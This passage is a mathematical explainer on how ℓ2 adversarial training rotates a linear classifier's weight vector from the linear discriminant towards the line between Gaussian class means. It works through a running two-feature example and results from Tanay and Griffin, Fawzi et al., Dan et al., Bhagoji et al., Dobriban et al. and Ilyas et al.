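# How ℓ2 adversarial training turns a linear classifier's gradient towards the line between the class means

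## What is the alignment angle, and why does an accurate classifier point away from the class means?

Adversarial training trains a classifier to withstand small, deliberate changes to its inputs. Researchers developed it after discovering that barely visible changes to a picture can change the answers of image classifiers with excellent test scores. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training also changes the direction in which a classifier is most sensitive. This side effect is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, where a single vector fully describes that direction. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that, for two Gaussian classes, adversarial training turns this vector towards the line joining the class means. Their argument presupposes that ordinary training leaves the vector pointing elsewhere, which it often does for reasons that have little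 to do with adversaries.

### Linear classifiers, gradients and attacks

A linear classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel, and computes a score

s(x) = w·x + b.

A linear classifier gives an input x the score w·x + b. The weight vector w holds one weight per feature, w·x is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight, and the constant b is the intercept. A positive score puts the input in class +1, and a negative score puts it in class −1. The inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. The weight vector is perpendicular to this boundary.

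The input gradient is the derivative of the score with respect to the input: it records how fast the score changes as each feature changes. For a linear classifier it equals w at every input. Many classifiers output something other than the raw score. Logistic regression, for example, converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and training works with a loss, a number that grows as the score gets worse for the true label. Neither conversion affects the direction. If g is any differentiable monotonic function, the chain rule gives

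∇ₓ g(w·x + b) = g′(w·x + b) w,

and g′ is here a single number. It can lengthen w, shorten it or flip its sign, but it cannot rotate it. One can therefore speak of the gradient direction of a linear classifier without saying which output, or which input, one has in mind.

Suppose an adversary adds a perturbation δ to the input, and its ℓ2 norm ‖δ‖, or Euclidean length, can be at most the ℓ2 budget ε. The perturbation changes the score by w·δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this change is at most ε‖w‖, and it reaches this limit only when δ has length ε and points along w or directly against it. *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (Shi and Ding, 2019) uses this to test whether any perturbation within the budget changes the classification of x by trying only εw/‖w‖ and −εw/‖w‖. The input gradient is therefore also the direction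 of the worst ℓ2 attack.

Standard training picks the w and b that minimise the average loss on the training inputs as they stand. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst perturbation of each input:

minimise over w and b the average of max { L(w·(x + δ) + b, y) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε },

where y is the true label and L the loss. A standard classifier, below, is one that training or theory produces without an adversary, and a robust classifier is one produced against a stated budget. Their quality has two measures. Standard error is the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong as they are. Robust error is the share for which some perturbation within the budget leads to a wrong answer, and since the adversary may also do nothing, it is never lower than standard error.

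### The Gaussian model and the angle

Most of the theory uses one simple model of data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and given the label the input follows a normal distribution,

x ~ N(yμ, Σ).

Class +1 has mean μ and class −1 has mean −μ. Both classes share the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how inputs scatter around their class mean. When Σ is diagonal, its diagonal entries are the variances of the features. The class-separating vector, which joins the two means, is 2μ, so it points in the direction of μ. Because the means are symmetric about the origin and the labels are equally likely, the best boundary passes through the origin and the intercept can be zero.

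The alignment angle θ is the angle between the input gradient and the class-separating vector:

cos θ = w·μ / (‖w‖‖μ‖).

The alignment angle θ affects how large a perturbation an attack needs. A point x lies at distance |w·x|/‖w‖ from a boundary through the origin, so the class mean μ lies at distance w·μ/‖w‖ = ‖μ‖ cos θ. This distance is largest at θ = 0, where it equals ‖μ‖. It falls to half that at 60° and approaches zero as θ approaches 90°. The scores of a class scatter symmetrically around the score of its mean, so half of the inputs lie closer to the boundary than the mean does or are already on the wrong side. An adversary who can move each input by up to ‖μ‖ cos θ can therefore make the classifier wrong on half of all inputs.

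A small angle makes the best use of the separation between the class means but cannot increase it, and that separation limits how robust any choice of w can be. Shi and Ding point out that moving every input of one class by 2‖μ‖ along the class-separating direction exactly reproduces the other class's distribution, and no classifier can defend against that shift.

### Why the most accurate weights are Σ⁻¹μ

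For an input of class +1 the score w·x follows a one-dimensional normal distribution with mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw. The classifier errs when the score falls below zero. By symmetry the same holds for the other class, and the standard error is

Φ( −w·μ / √(wᵀΣw) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Making the error small means making the ratio w·μ/√(wᵀΣw) large. To find the best w, substitute u = Σ^(1/2)w. The ratio turns into u·(Σ^(−1/2)μ)/‖u‖, which is greatest when u points along Σ^(−1/2)μ. Undoing the substitution gives

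w ∝ Σ⁻¹μ,

with a ratio of √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ) at the optimum. Statisticians know this as the linear discriminant. No curved boundary improves on it in this model, because the logarithm of the ratio between the two class densities at x works out as 2μᵀΣ⁻¹x, which is itself linear in x.

For a diagonal Σ, the formula gives feature k the weight μₖ/σₖ², its mean divided by its variance. One division by σₖ converts the raw feature into standard deviations, so that features in different units become comparable. The other gives μₖ/σₖ, the number of standard deviations between the feature's class mean and zero, which measures how much evidence the feature carries. A feature with a tiny mean difference can be excellent evidence if its noise is even smaller, and it then receives a very large weight per unit of movement.

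A small example, which will serve throughout, has two features, with Σ = diag(1, 0.01) and μ = (2, 0.2). The first feature has mean 2 and standard deviation 1; the second has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. Each mean sits two standard deviations from zero, so the two features are equally good evidence, and either one alone gives a standard error of about 2.3%. The most accurate weights are

Σ⁻¹μ = (2/1, 0.2/0.01) = (2, 20).

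Using both features lowers the error to about 0.23%. But the weight vector now points almost entirely along the second feature, while μ points almost entirely along the first. The angle between them is 78.6°, so the class mean lies only 0.40 from the boundary even though its length is ‖μ‖ = 2.01.

The worst attack on the mean of class +1 mostly changes the second feature. It moves the first feature by about 0.04, from 2 to 1.96, and the second by about 0.40, from 0.2 to roughly −0.2. The step is short in Euclidean distance, but the change in the second feature is about four standard deviations, which natural noise would almost never produce. The most accurate classifier relies on such changes being rare. An adversary with an ℓ2 budget, however, can move equally far in every direction, whatever the variance there. The robust weights therefore come from adding the same amount to every variance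 before dividing by it, as the next section shows.

We can also rotate the example's coordinates so that one axis lies along μ and the other is perpendicular to it. The class means do not differ along the perpendicular axis, yet most of the weight vector lies there because the noise along the two axes is correlated. The correlation is about −0.7, so a classifier can use the perpendicular coordinate to cancel about half the variance of the noise along μ. A large angle may therefore mean only that the classifier is using one direction to reduce the noise in another, not that it has found a hidden difference between the class means.

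The angle is not always large. It is zero whenever μ lies along a principal axis of Σ, and so in particular when noise is equal in all directions, Σ = σ²I. That is the case Shi and Ding study. There the most accurate classifier simply uses μ as its weights, and any tilt costs accuracy as well as robustness, because the standard error is Φ(−‖μ‖ cos θ/σ). With ‖μ‖/σ = 3 it is about 0.1% at θ = 0 and about 6.7% at 60°. In general the condition number κ, the largest eigenvalue of Σ divided by the smallest, caps the angle. A classical inequality of Kantorovich implies that for w = Σ⁻¹μ

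cos θ ≥ 2√κ / (1 + κ).

For κ = 100, the right-hand side is 0.198, which corresponds to an angle of 78.6°. The running example has κ = 100 and reaches this angle, the largest possible for its condition number. Most choices of μ with the same Σ would give a smaller angle.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016) gave a geometric account of the same angle three years before the Gaussian argument, in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. Their reference is the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class with the closer mean. Its weight vector is the class-separating vector. They define the deviation angle of any other linear classifier as the angle between its weight vector and the class-separating vector, which is θ with the class means measured from data.

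Tanay and Griffin justify this choice of angle by reflecting the mean of one class in the decision boundary. The mirror image is the nearest point with an equally confident score for the opposite class. If it coincides with the other class's mean, the smallest change that reverses the classifier's score also turns one average image into the other, so the change is not adversarial. If the mirror image lies almost on top of the original mean, a nearly invisible change reverses a confident answer. Tanay and Griffin define adversarial strength as the arctangent of the distance from the mirror image to the other mean divided by the distance from the mirror image to the original mean. When the boundary passes through the midpoint of the means, these distances are 2‖μ‖ sin θ and 2‖μ‖ cos θ, so the strength equals θ. In the running example, the mirror image lies 3.94 from the other mean and 0.80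 from the original. When the boundary misses the midpoint, adversarial examples are stronger for one class than for the other, and a single angle no longer fully describes their strength.

The central claim of the paper is that accuracy does little to hold this angle down. Take any linear boundary and tilt its weight vector towards some direction in which the data barely vary. Since no input extends far in that direction, hardly any input changes sides. For normally distributed data with variance v along the tilting direction and V along the untilted part of the weights, tilting from inclination α to inclination β changes the classification of a share

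(1/π) [ arctan(√(v/V) tan β) − arctan(√(v/V) tan α) ]

of the inputs. With V = 1 and v = 10⁻⁶, a tilt from 9° to 81° reclassifies 0.2% of them. With v = 0 it reclassifies none. Whenever the data have directions of low variance orthogonal to the class-separating vector, any boundary has a tilted neighbour that performs almost identically and has an angle as close to 90° as one likes.

In the running example, the tilt given by the Gaussian formula lowers the standard error from about 2.2%, for a classifier with weights μ, to 0.23%, for one with weights Σ⁻¹μ. In the argument just described, accuracy doesn't prevent tilt, but tilt need not improve accuracy. Tanay and Griffin separate the two cases at the angle of the least tilted linear classifier that reaches the lowest possible error. Tilt up to that angle can improve accuracy, but they attribute any further tilt, which brings no improvement,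 to overfitting, the fitting of accidents in the training sample.

They built an artificial task in which only overfitting could make the classifier deviate from the nearest-centroid direction. Each image was 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that was black in one class and white in the other. They trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that maximises the gap between the classes, and its direction matched the nearest-centroid direction. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which makes an error below 2.5% on new images impossible but leaves the nearest-centroid classifier optimal. With regularisation, a penalty that lets the support vector machine misclassify a few training points, it deviated by 2.9°. Without regularisation, it classified every training image correctly, including the noise images, and deviated by 87.3°.

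Both kinds of tilt occurred in classifiers trained on real images. Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines to distinguish 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. They used seven values of the parameter C, from 10⁻⁵ to 10, where a smaller C means stronger regularisation. The angle rose almost linearly with the logarithm of C, from 4.3° to 82.8°. Test error was lowest at C = 10⁻², where the angle would be around 45° by interpolation, so accuracy on new digits improved over about the first half of the range. For C = 0.1 and above, training error approached zero while test error climbed.

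At the strongest regularisation, the weights looked like the average 3 minus the average 7. As regularisation weakened, they departed from this difference in smooth, coarse patterns up to C = 10⁻², then came to look like random noise. To analyse the tilt, the space orthogonal to the class-separating vector was split into 27 blocks, ordered by how much the training images varied within them. High-variance blocks contributed most of the tilt at moderate regularisation, and low-variance blocks contributed more as overfitting set in. The weights never had a component in the blocks with no variance, where there was nothing to fit. At the best setting, the weights used each block roughly in proportion to its spread, whereas the formula Σ⁻¹μ divides by variance. This doesn't contradict the formula, which assumes a known Σ and no regularisation, but it is a reason not to read Σ⁻¹μ as a description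 of what a well-tuned classifier learns from real images.

Preprocessing made the angle larger still. Tanay and Griffin rescaled each pixel to equal variance before training, and in another run applied whitening, which rescales all principal directions to equal variance. Test error was slightly lower than on raw pixels, at 1.2% with pixel rescaling and 1.5% with whitening. Measured in pixel space, the weights were at 85.5° and 90.0° to the class-separating vector, respectively. After whitening, a perturbation of length around 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to change the class, because whitening had magnified rounding errors in directions that should have had no variance. Tanay and Griffin count both results as overfitting. The experiment doesn't show whether a less tilted boundary could have matched those error rates, but it does show that a linear classifier can do very well on ordinary test images while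 its gradient is almost perpendicular to the difference between the class means.

### How regularisation controls the angle

The MNIST figures raise the question of why a penalty on weights should affect a direction at all. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, trace it to the length of w. A score is the distance to the boundary multiplied by ‖w‖, so ‖w‖ sets the scale on which the loss sees distances. When ‖w‖ is large, the usual losses penalise only the misclassified inputs, and training concentrates on getting those few right. When ‖w‖ is small, the losses are nearly straight lines over the whole data set. Every input then counts equally, and minimising the loss amounts to maximising the average signed distance between the inputs and the boundary, with misclassified inputs counted as negative. For two classes of equal size with means i and j that average is

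½‖j − i‖ cos θ,

which is the distance formula ‖μ‖ cos θ again, this time for any data and any intercept. The only way to raise it is to reduce θ. An L2 penalty, which charges for ‖w‖², keeps w short and so pulls the classifier towards the nearest-centroid direction.

They trained 81 support vector machines on each pair of MNIST digits, with 3,000 images per class, and found that the boundary tilted towards low-variance directions as the penalty weakened. Pairs that are hard to separate, such as 7s and 9s, were affected more than easy ones, such as 0s and 1s. The formula does not depend on the intercept, which became a problem when the penalty was very strong. The boundary between 1s and 8s then had a good direction but a bad position, and both training and test errors were very high. They describe weight decay, the form this penalty takes in neural networks, as a simple kind of adversarial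 training. For linear classifiers, the two methods do have a similar effect on the boundary's direction, though they minimise different objectives.

### Is it the angle or the dimension?

Tanay and Griffin disputed Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 explanation, which attributes adversarial examples to high dimension because tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the score. They argued that the score of the unperturbed image also grows with the number of pixels, so the ratio of the two stays the same. They enlarged the images of 3s and 7s to 200 by 200, more than fifty times as many pixels, and added a little noise. The support vector machine had a 2.7% error rate at both sizes. The perturbation needed to mislead it on 99% of the test digits grew from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the image's side length, and looked no subtler.

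A survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), presents the two accounts as rivals. According to its summary, the required perturbation shrinks as the degree of tilt decreases, whereas it shrinks as the deviation angle increases. The two descriptions would agree if the survey's tilt were measured from the surface on which the data lie instead of from the nearest-centroid boundary. In any case, the distance formula is enough to decide between the accounts for linear classifiers under ℓ2 attacks, because dimension can affect the distance only through ‖μ‖ and θ.

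### A ceiling from the distance between the means

Even a perfectly aligned classifier can be fragile, if the means are close together. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a limit that holds for every linear classifier, however one trains it. They measure robustness as ρ, the average length of the smallest perturbation that flips the classifier's answer. For two equally likely classes, a zero intercept and inputs no longer than M, they show that

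ρ ≤ ½‖m₊ − m₋‖ + 2MR,

where m₊ and m₋ are the class means and R is the standard error. In the notation used here the first term is ‖μ‖.

An input's distance from the boundary equals its signed distance, which is positive if the classifier is right and negative if it is wrong, plus a correction of twice the distance when it is wrong. The signed distance averages to ‖μ‖ cos θ, and the correction averages at most 2MR. Fawzi and colleagues replace cos θ by its largest value, 1, so their bound depends on the classifier only through its error. Strictly speaking, their assumption of bounded inputs excludes Gaussian data, but the decomposition doesn't need that assumption, and the correction is small when errors are rare. An accurate linear classifier therefore has an average robustness close to ‖μ‖ cos θ, so it can't be much more robust than ‖μ‖.

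Their measurements show how low that ceiling can be. For MNIST 4s against 5s, with every image scaled to unit length, half the distance between the class means was 0.14. A linear support vector machine with 7.0% test error had an average robustness of 0.08, while the average distance from a training image to the nearest one of the other class was 0.72. For photographs of aeroplanes against cars, the corresponding figures were 0.06, 0.04 and 0.39, with a test error of 21.3%. If the digit classes were balanced, cos θ was at most 0.08/0.14, so θ was roughly 55° or more, give or take a few degrees for rounding. Perfect alignment would have raised the digit classifier's robustness to about 0.14, far short of 0.72.

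An invented task in the same paper is an extreme example of this. Each image contains one line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also slightly brighter in the first class and darker by the same amount in the second. Averaged over all positions of the line, the classes differ only in brightness. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels makes no errors and has an angle of exactly zero, and its robustness equals the ceiling, which is 0.1 for the brightness difference used in the paper. For four-pixel images, the paper also gives a quadratic classifier that responds to the line's orientation. Its robustness is about 0.71, however small the brightness difference is.

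## How does an ℓ2 budget turn the best linear classifier?

In the task with vertical and horizontal lines, a curved classifier was far more robust than any linear one could be. In the Gaussian model, however, a linear classifier has the lowest robust error of all classifiers for every ℓ2 budget ε, provided the two classes are equally likely and share a covariance matrix Σ. A short formula gives its weights, which equal the linear discriminant Σ⁻¹μ when ε = 0 and turn towards μ as ε grows.

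### The optimal robust classifier

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved this for a wide range of adversaries, including those with an ℓ2 budget. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, restated the result in a simpler form. Let z be the vector that solves

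minimise (μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z) subject to ‖z‖ ≤ ε.

The classifier with the lowest robust error has weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z),

and its robust error is Φ( −√((μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z)) ).

The vector z describes an attack that ignores individual inputs, subtracting z from everything in class +1 and adding z to everything in class −1. This moves the class means to μ − z and −(μ − z) and leaves the covariance unchanged. The classes are still Gaussian but harder to tell apart. The expression that z minimises is the squared distance between the new mean and the origin, measured in standard deviations. So z is the most damaging shift the budget allows, and w is the linear discriminant for the shifted classes.

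Dan and colleagues' proof implies that a more refined attack would do no better against these weights. The proof starts with a lower bound on the robust error of any classifier, linear or not. An adversary with budget ε can apply the shift, so a classifier's robust error is at least its standard error on the shifted data. That standard error is at least the error of the linear discriminant for the shifted data, which is the figure given above.

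The robust error of w equals this floor. At the minimum, w and z must point in the same direction, because otherwise the adversary could move z along the sphere of radius ε and bring the classes closer together. The worst attack on w is a step of length ε along w towards the boundary, which is therefore −z in class +1 and +z in class −1. An adversary who chooses a separate perturbation for each input thus does no better against w than one who shifts whole classes.

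The argument also shows that no other classifier has an equally low robust error. Such a classifier would also have to be optimal on the shifted data, where the optimum is unique, apart from changes on a set of inputs with probability zero.

Bhagoji and colleagues use another method, which also covers non-Gaussian data. They pair the inputs of one class with those of the other. If two inputs lie within 2ε of each other, the adversary can move both to the same point, and any classifier must then get at least one of them wrong. Such a pair has a value of 0, and every other pair has a value of 1. If C is the smallest average value that any pairing gives, the lowest possible robust error is (1 − C)/2. For Gaussian classes, shifting both by z and pairing the inputs that then coincide gives this smallest average.

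For real images, a computer has to search for the pairing. Bhagoji and colleagues ran this search on 2,000 MNIST 3s and 2,000 7s, then compared the resulting lower bound on error with the error of a convolutional network trained against ℓ2 attacks. The network's error was above the bound, and beyond ε = 3.8 its training no longer converged. The pairing gives the unavoidable error on those images but not a practical classifier that achieves it, whereas the formula for the Gaussian model gives both.

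### From the budget to a ridge term

The formula for w still contains the unknown vector z. For an ℓ2 budget between 0 and ‖μ‖, a single number determines both. The adversary would like to choose z = μ, which would merge the classes, but the budget is too small for that. So z uses the whole budget, and its length is ε. Since w and z point in the same direction, there is a positive number λ with

z = λw.

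Substituting this into w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z) and multiplying both sides by Σ gives

Σw = μ − λw.

Collecting the terms with w gives (Σ + λI)w = μ, and therefore

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ.

The length of z supplies the link to the budget:

ε = ‖z‖ = λ‖(Σ + λI)⁻¹μ‖.

The number λ is called the ridge term, after ridge regression, where statisticians add a constant to the variances in the same way. It has the units of a variance, whereas ε has the units of a distance. Along each principal axis k of Σ, with variance σₖ² and mean μₖ, the optimal weight changes from μₖ/σₖ² to

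μₖ / (σₖ² + λ).

The squared budget is the sum over all axes of

( λ / (σₖ² + λ) )² μₖ².

As λ rises from zero to infinity, each fraction λ/(σₖ² + λ) rises from 0 to 1, so the budget ε rises steadily from 0 to ‖μ‖. Each budget between those limits therefore corresponds to exactly one ridge term λ. There is usually no simple formula for λ in terms of ε, but a computer can find λ quickly by trial and error.

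The fraction λ/(σₖ² + λ) is also the share of the class mean that the adversary removes along axis k. The adversary removes nearly all of it along axes whose variance is small compared with λ, and hardly any along axes whose variance is large. This is because the adversary reduces a distance measured in standard deviations, so a step of a given length reduces it most where the standard deviation is smallest. The standard classifier puts its largest weights per unit of mean difference on these axes.

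Adding independent Gaussian noise of variance λ to every feature also produces the ridge form, because the covariance becomes Σ + λI and the linear discriminant for the noisy data is (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ. Ordinary training on inputs with the right amount of noise therefore has the same target weights as adversarial training.

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, noticed a similar connection for Σ = σ²I, but with a different amount of noise. At ε = ‖μ‖/2 their formula adds a variance of 3σ², while the ridge term is σ². Their amount makes the standard error on noisy data equal to the robust error on clean data, while the ridge term reproduces the robust classifier's weights. The two amounts give different boundaries only when one class is more common than the other.

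As ε approaches ‖μ‖, the ridge term grows without limit, Σ becomes negligible beside λI, and the direction of w approaches that of μ. At ε = ‖μ‖ the adversary can choose z = μ. Both shifted classes are then centred on the origin with the same covariance, so no classifier can beat chance. For this reason, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), which studies simplified transformer networks on this kind of data, assumes a budget below ‖μ‖. Unless the angle between w and μ is already zero at ε = 0, the optimal w aligns exactly with μ only in the limit where classification becomes impossible.

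### The running example

The running example has Σ = diag(1, 0.01) and μ = (2, 0.2), so the robust weights are 2/(1 + λ) and 0.2/(0.01 + λ). The arithmetic is easiest when λ is chosen first and the budget is computed from it. For λ = 0.1, both weights equal 1.82, and the budget is 0.1 × √(1.82² + 1.82²) = 0.257. The weight vector is at 45° to the first axis and μ is at 5.7°, so the alignment angle is 39.3°. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

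| Budget ε | Ridge term λ | Robust weights | Angle θ | Standard error of robust weights | Robust error of robust weights | Robust error of standard weights (2, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (2, 20) | 78.6° | 0.23% | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | (1.98, 10) | 73.1° | 0.36% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.26 | 0.1 | (1.82, 1.82) | 39.3° | 1.4% | 3.4% | 15.8% |
| 1.02 | 1 | (1.00, 0.20) | 5.5° | 2.1% | 15.9% | over 99.9% |
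| 1.83 | 10 | (0.18, 0.02) | 0.6° | 2.2% | 42.8% | over 99.9% |

The robust errors come from a formula that holds for any linear classifier through the origin. The worst attack lowers the score of a class +1 input by ε‖w‖, so the robust error is

Φ( −(w·μ − ε‖w‖) / √(wᵀΣw) ).

At ε = 0.257, the standard weights (2, 20) give class +1 a mean score of 8 with a standard deviation of 2.83. The attack lowers the mean by 5.17, leaving it one standard deviation above zero, so the error is 15.8%. Only the direction of w matters, so the robust weights can be written as (1, 1). They give a mean score of 2.2 with a standard deviation of 1.005. The attack lowers this mean by 0.36, leaving it 1.83 standard deviations above zero, so the error is 3.4%. However, the robust weights raise the error without an attack from 0.23% to 1.4%.

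At this budget, the adversary shifts the means by z = (0.18, 0.18), which removes 9% of the first feature's mean and 91% of the second's. The first mean is still 1.82 standard deviations from zero, but the second is only 0.18 away, so the robust classifier gives the second feature less weight.

Most of the turn happens by ε = 0.26, a budget of 13% of ‖μ‖. The angle falls by only about 5° up to ε = 0.10, because halving the second weight from 20 to 10 still leaves it dominant, and then falls by another 34° by ε = 0.26. The weights turn mainly while the ridge term λ lies between the smallest and largest variances, here 0.01 and 1. Below that range, λ barely changes any denominator, and above it the denominators are already nearly equal.

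The best angle balances the boundary's distance from the class mean against the spread of the inputs, so turning further than the formula prescribes raises the robust error. At ε = 0.257, a classifier with weights μ, which is perfectly aligned, has a robust error of 3.9%, compared with 3.4% at the prescribed 39.3°. Its boundary is further from the class mean (2.01 instead of 1.56), but the inputs also vary more in its direction, with a standard deviation of 0.99 instead of 0.71.

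### Why the angle can only fall

One example cannot rule out that, for some other Σ and μ, a growing budget first turns the weights away from μ. Dan et al. and Bhagoji et al. study error rates, not this angle. The proof below is not from either paper and uses only elementary tools. It covers more than the ridge form because the likelihood-based model in the next section changes the variances by a different rule.

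**Lemma.** Suppose two covariance matrices have the same eigenvectors, with variances aₖ and bₖ along eigenvector k. If bₖ/aₖ never increases as bₖ increases, then for every μ, the angle between μ and the weights μₖ/bₖ is no larger than the angle between μ and the weights μₖ/aₖ.

For the robust classifier, a contains the variances plus a small ridge term, and b contains the same variances plus a larger ridge term. The condition is that going from a to b increases small variances by a larger factor than large ones, without reversing their order.

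The proof begins by writing the cosine in terms of averages. Give each axis the share pₖ = μₖ²/‖μ‖². These shares add up to one, so they can serve as the weights of an average, written avg. For the classifier with weights μₖ/bₖ,

cos θ_b = avg(1/b) / √avg(1/b²),

and the same formula with a in place of b gives cos θ_a. Now let rₖ = bₖ/aₖ, so that 1/aₖ = rₖ/bₖ. The next step is to compare the two classifiers through the ratios of their averages:

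- avg(1/a) / avg(1/b) equals M₁(r), the average of r with shares proportional to pₖ/bₖ;
- avg(1/a²) / avg(1/b²) equals M₂(r²), the average of r² with shares proportional to pₖ/bₖ².

These averages satisfy

M₂(r²) ≥ M₂(r)² ≥ M₁(r)².

The left-hand inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz: the average of a square is at least the square of the average. The other one follows from the reweighting. Going from M₁ to M₂ multiplies each share by 1/bₖ, which favours the axes where b is small. By assumption r is largest there, so the average of r cannot fall. Together the inequalities give

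avg(1/a²) / avg(1/b²) ≥ ( avg(1/a) / avg(1/b) )²,

and rearranging this gives cos θ_b ≥ cos θ_a, which proves the lemma.

To apply it, take two budgets below ‖μ‖ with ridge terms λ₁ < λ₂. Then aₖ = σₖ² + λ₁ and bₖ = σₖ² + λ₂, and the ratio is

bₖ/aₖ = 1 + (λ₂ − λ₁) / (σₖ² + λ₁).

As σₖ² rises, the ratio falls and bₖ rises, so the condition holds. A larger ℓ2 budget therefore never increases the alignment angle of the optimal classifier, for any mean vector and any shared covariance matrix.

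The angle stays the same only if Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality, which requires r to be equal on all axes where μ has a component. Those axes must then have the same variance, so μ lies in a single eigenspace of Σ and the angle is zero at every budget. Otherwise, the angle strictly decreases as the budget grows.

Kantorovich's inequality also applies to Σ + λI, so the bound on the angle depends on the ridge term λ. Once λ equals the largest variance, the condition number of Σ + λI is below 2 and the angle is at most 19.5°, whatever μ is. The budget is then at least half of ‖μ‖, because the adversary removes at least half the mean along every axis. Guaranteeing a small angle for every μ therefore takes a large budget, although the weights in the running example complete half their turn at a much smaller budget.

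### When the direction does not change

If Σ is a multiple of the identity, the whole space is one eigenspace, and the ℓ2 budget has no effect on the direction for any μ. Bhagoji and colleagues explain this as a match between the adversary and the data. If the budget limited √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), the length of the perturbation in standard deviations, instead of its Euclidean length, the worst shift would be proportional to μ, and Σ⁻¹μ would be optimal at every budget. The turn therefore comes from a mismatch between how the adversary measures distance and how the data vary. Because the ℓ2 norm weights all directions equally, the mismatch disappears completely only if the data vary equally in all directions.

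The best classifier can keep the same direction at every budget and still be much less robust on one data set than on another. Dan and colleagues measure the difficulty of robust classification by 2√((μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z)), which they call the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, and show that data sets that are equally easy without an adversary can differ greatly with one. This happens with an ℓ2 budget if the running example keeps its covariance but has its whole mean difference in one feature, with μ = (2.83, 0) or μ = (0, 0.283). The standard error is 0.23% in both cases, and the angle is zero at every budget. At ε = 0.257, the lowest possible robust error is 0.5% for the first mean vector and about 40% for the second.

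A budget can also move the boundary without turning it. Dobriban and colleagues worked out the optimal robust classifier for Σ = σ²I when one class is more common than the other. Its weights still point along μ, but its intercept depends on the budget. In one of their examples, ‖μ‖ = 1, σ = 1, ε = 0.5, and 20% of inputs belong to class +1. By their formula, the budget moves the boundary from 0.69 to 1.39 along the direction of μ. The mean of class +1 lies at 1, so the robust classifier misclassifies more than half of that class even without an attack.

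For a general covariance Σ, Dobriban and colleagues prove that the weights point along μ at every budget if μ lies in the eigenspace of Σ with the smallest variance. The ridge form shows that this condition is stricter than necessary. If μ lies in any eigenspace of Σ, with variance s, then (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ = μ/(s + λ), which is parallel to μ.

The extra restriction appears to come from a slip in the proof sketch. The argument requires the half-spaces whose probability grows least when the boundary moves outwards by ε, and the sketch takes these to be the ones with boundaries perpendicular to the axes of lowest variance. But a step of length ε covers ε/σₖ standard deviations along axis k, so the probability grows least along the axes of highest variance. The sketch uses Σ^(1/2) where the change of coordinates requires Σ^(−1/2). The theorem also multiplies the intercept by √s where the ratio of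 the class densities gives s, which matters only for unequal classes.

Neither eigenspaces nor equal classes are in fact necessary for the ridge form. The worst attack on a linear classifier with these weights is the shift by z wherever the boundary lies, so Dan and colleagues' argument carries over to unequal classes without change. If π is the share of class +1, the optimal robust classifier still has weights w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ with the same λ, and it chooses class +1 when

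w·x > ½ ln( (1 − π)/π ).

In some cases, even the smallest budget has a large effect. Tanay and Griffin described a classifier that tilts towards a direction in which the data do not vary at all. This tilt leaves standard error unchanged but raises robust error, because it makes w longer and so increases the damage ε‖w‖, while w·μ and the spread of the scores stay the same. For any positive λ, the ridge form gives such a direction a weight of exactly zero. Dobriban and colleagues prove more generally, for any norm and without assuming Gaussian data, that if some coordinates are zero for every input, a classifier can ignore them without raising its robust error.

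## What did the 2019 gradient-alignment theorem prove?

In the previous section, the classifier that turns towards μ is the one with the lowest robust error. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proves its alignment theorem for a different learner, which fits a Gaussian distribution to each class while an adversary moves the inputs so that they fit badly. The theorem shows only that adversarial training reduces the largest angle that any class mean can produce between the gradient and the line between the means. The paper's formula for the learned covariance supports the stronger claim that the angle falls for every mean.

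The paper argues more broadly that many adversarial examples exploit non-robust features, patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. Most of its evidence comes from image networks. The role of these features can be worked out exactly in the Gaussian setting, and Ilyas and colleagues use that analysis to explain why the gradients of robust image networks look more meaningful to people.

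### Fitting a distribution under attack

The data are the two classes used so far, N(μ, Σ) and N(−μ, Σ). The learner chooses a mean μ_r and a covariance Σ_r that minimise the average negative log-likelihood, a loss that is large when the fitted distribution makes an input improbable. For an input x of class y the loss is, apart from a constant,

½ (x − yμ_r)ᵀ Σ_r⁻¹ (x − yμ_r) + ½ log det Σ_r.

The first term is half the squared distance from the learned class mean, measured in learned standard deviations. The second term keeps the learner from shrinking that distance by inflating the covariance. The model assigns a new input x to the class that gives it the smaller loss, so the sign of x·Σ_r⁻¹μ_r determines the class. The fitted model is therefore a linear classifier with weights Σ_r⁻¹μ_r. Without an adversary, the learner recovers the true μ and Σ, and the weights are those of the linear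 discriminant. With an adversary, the learner minimises the average of the largest loss that a perturbation of length up to ε can cause.

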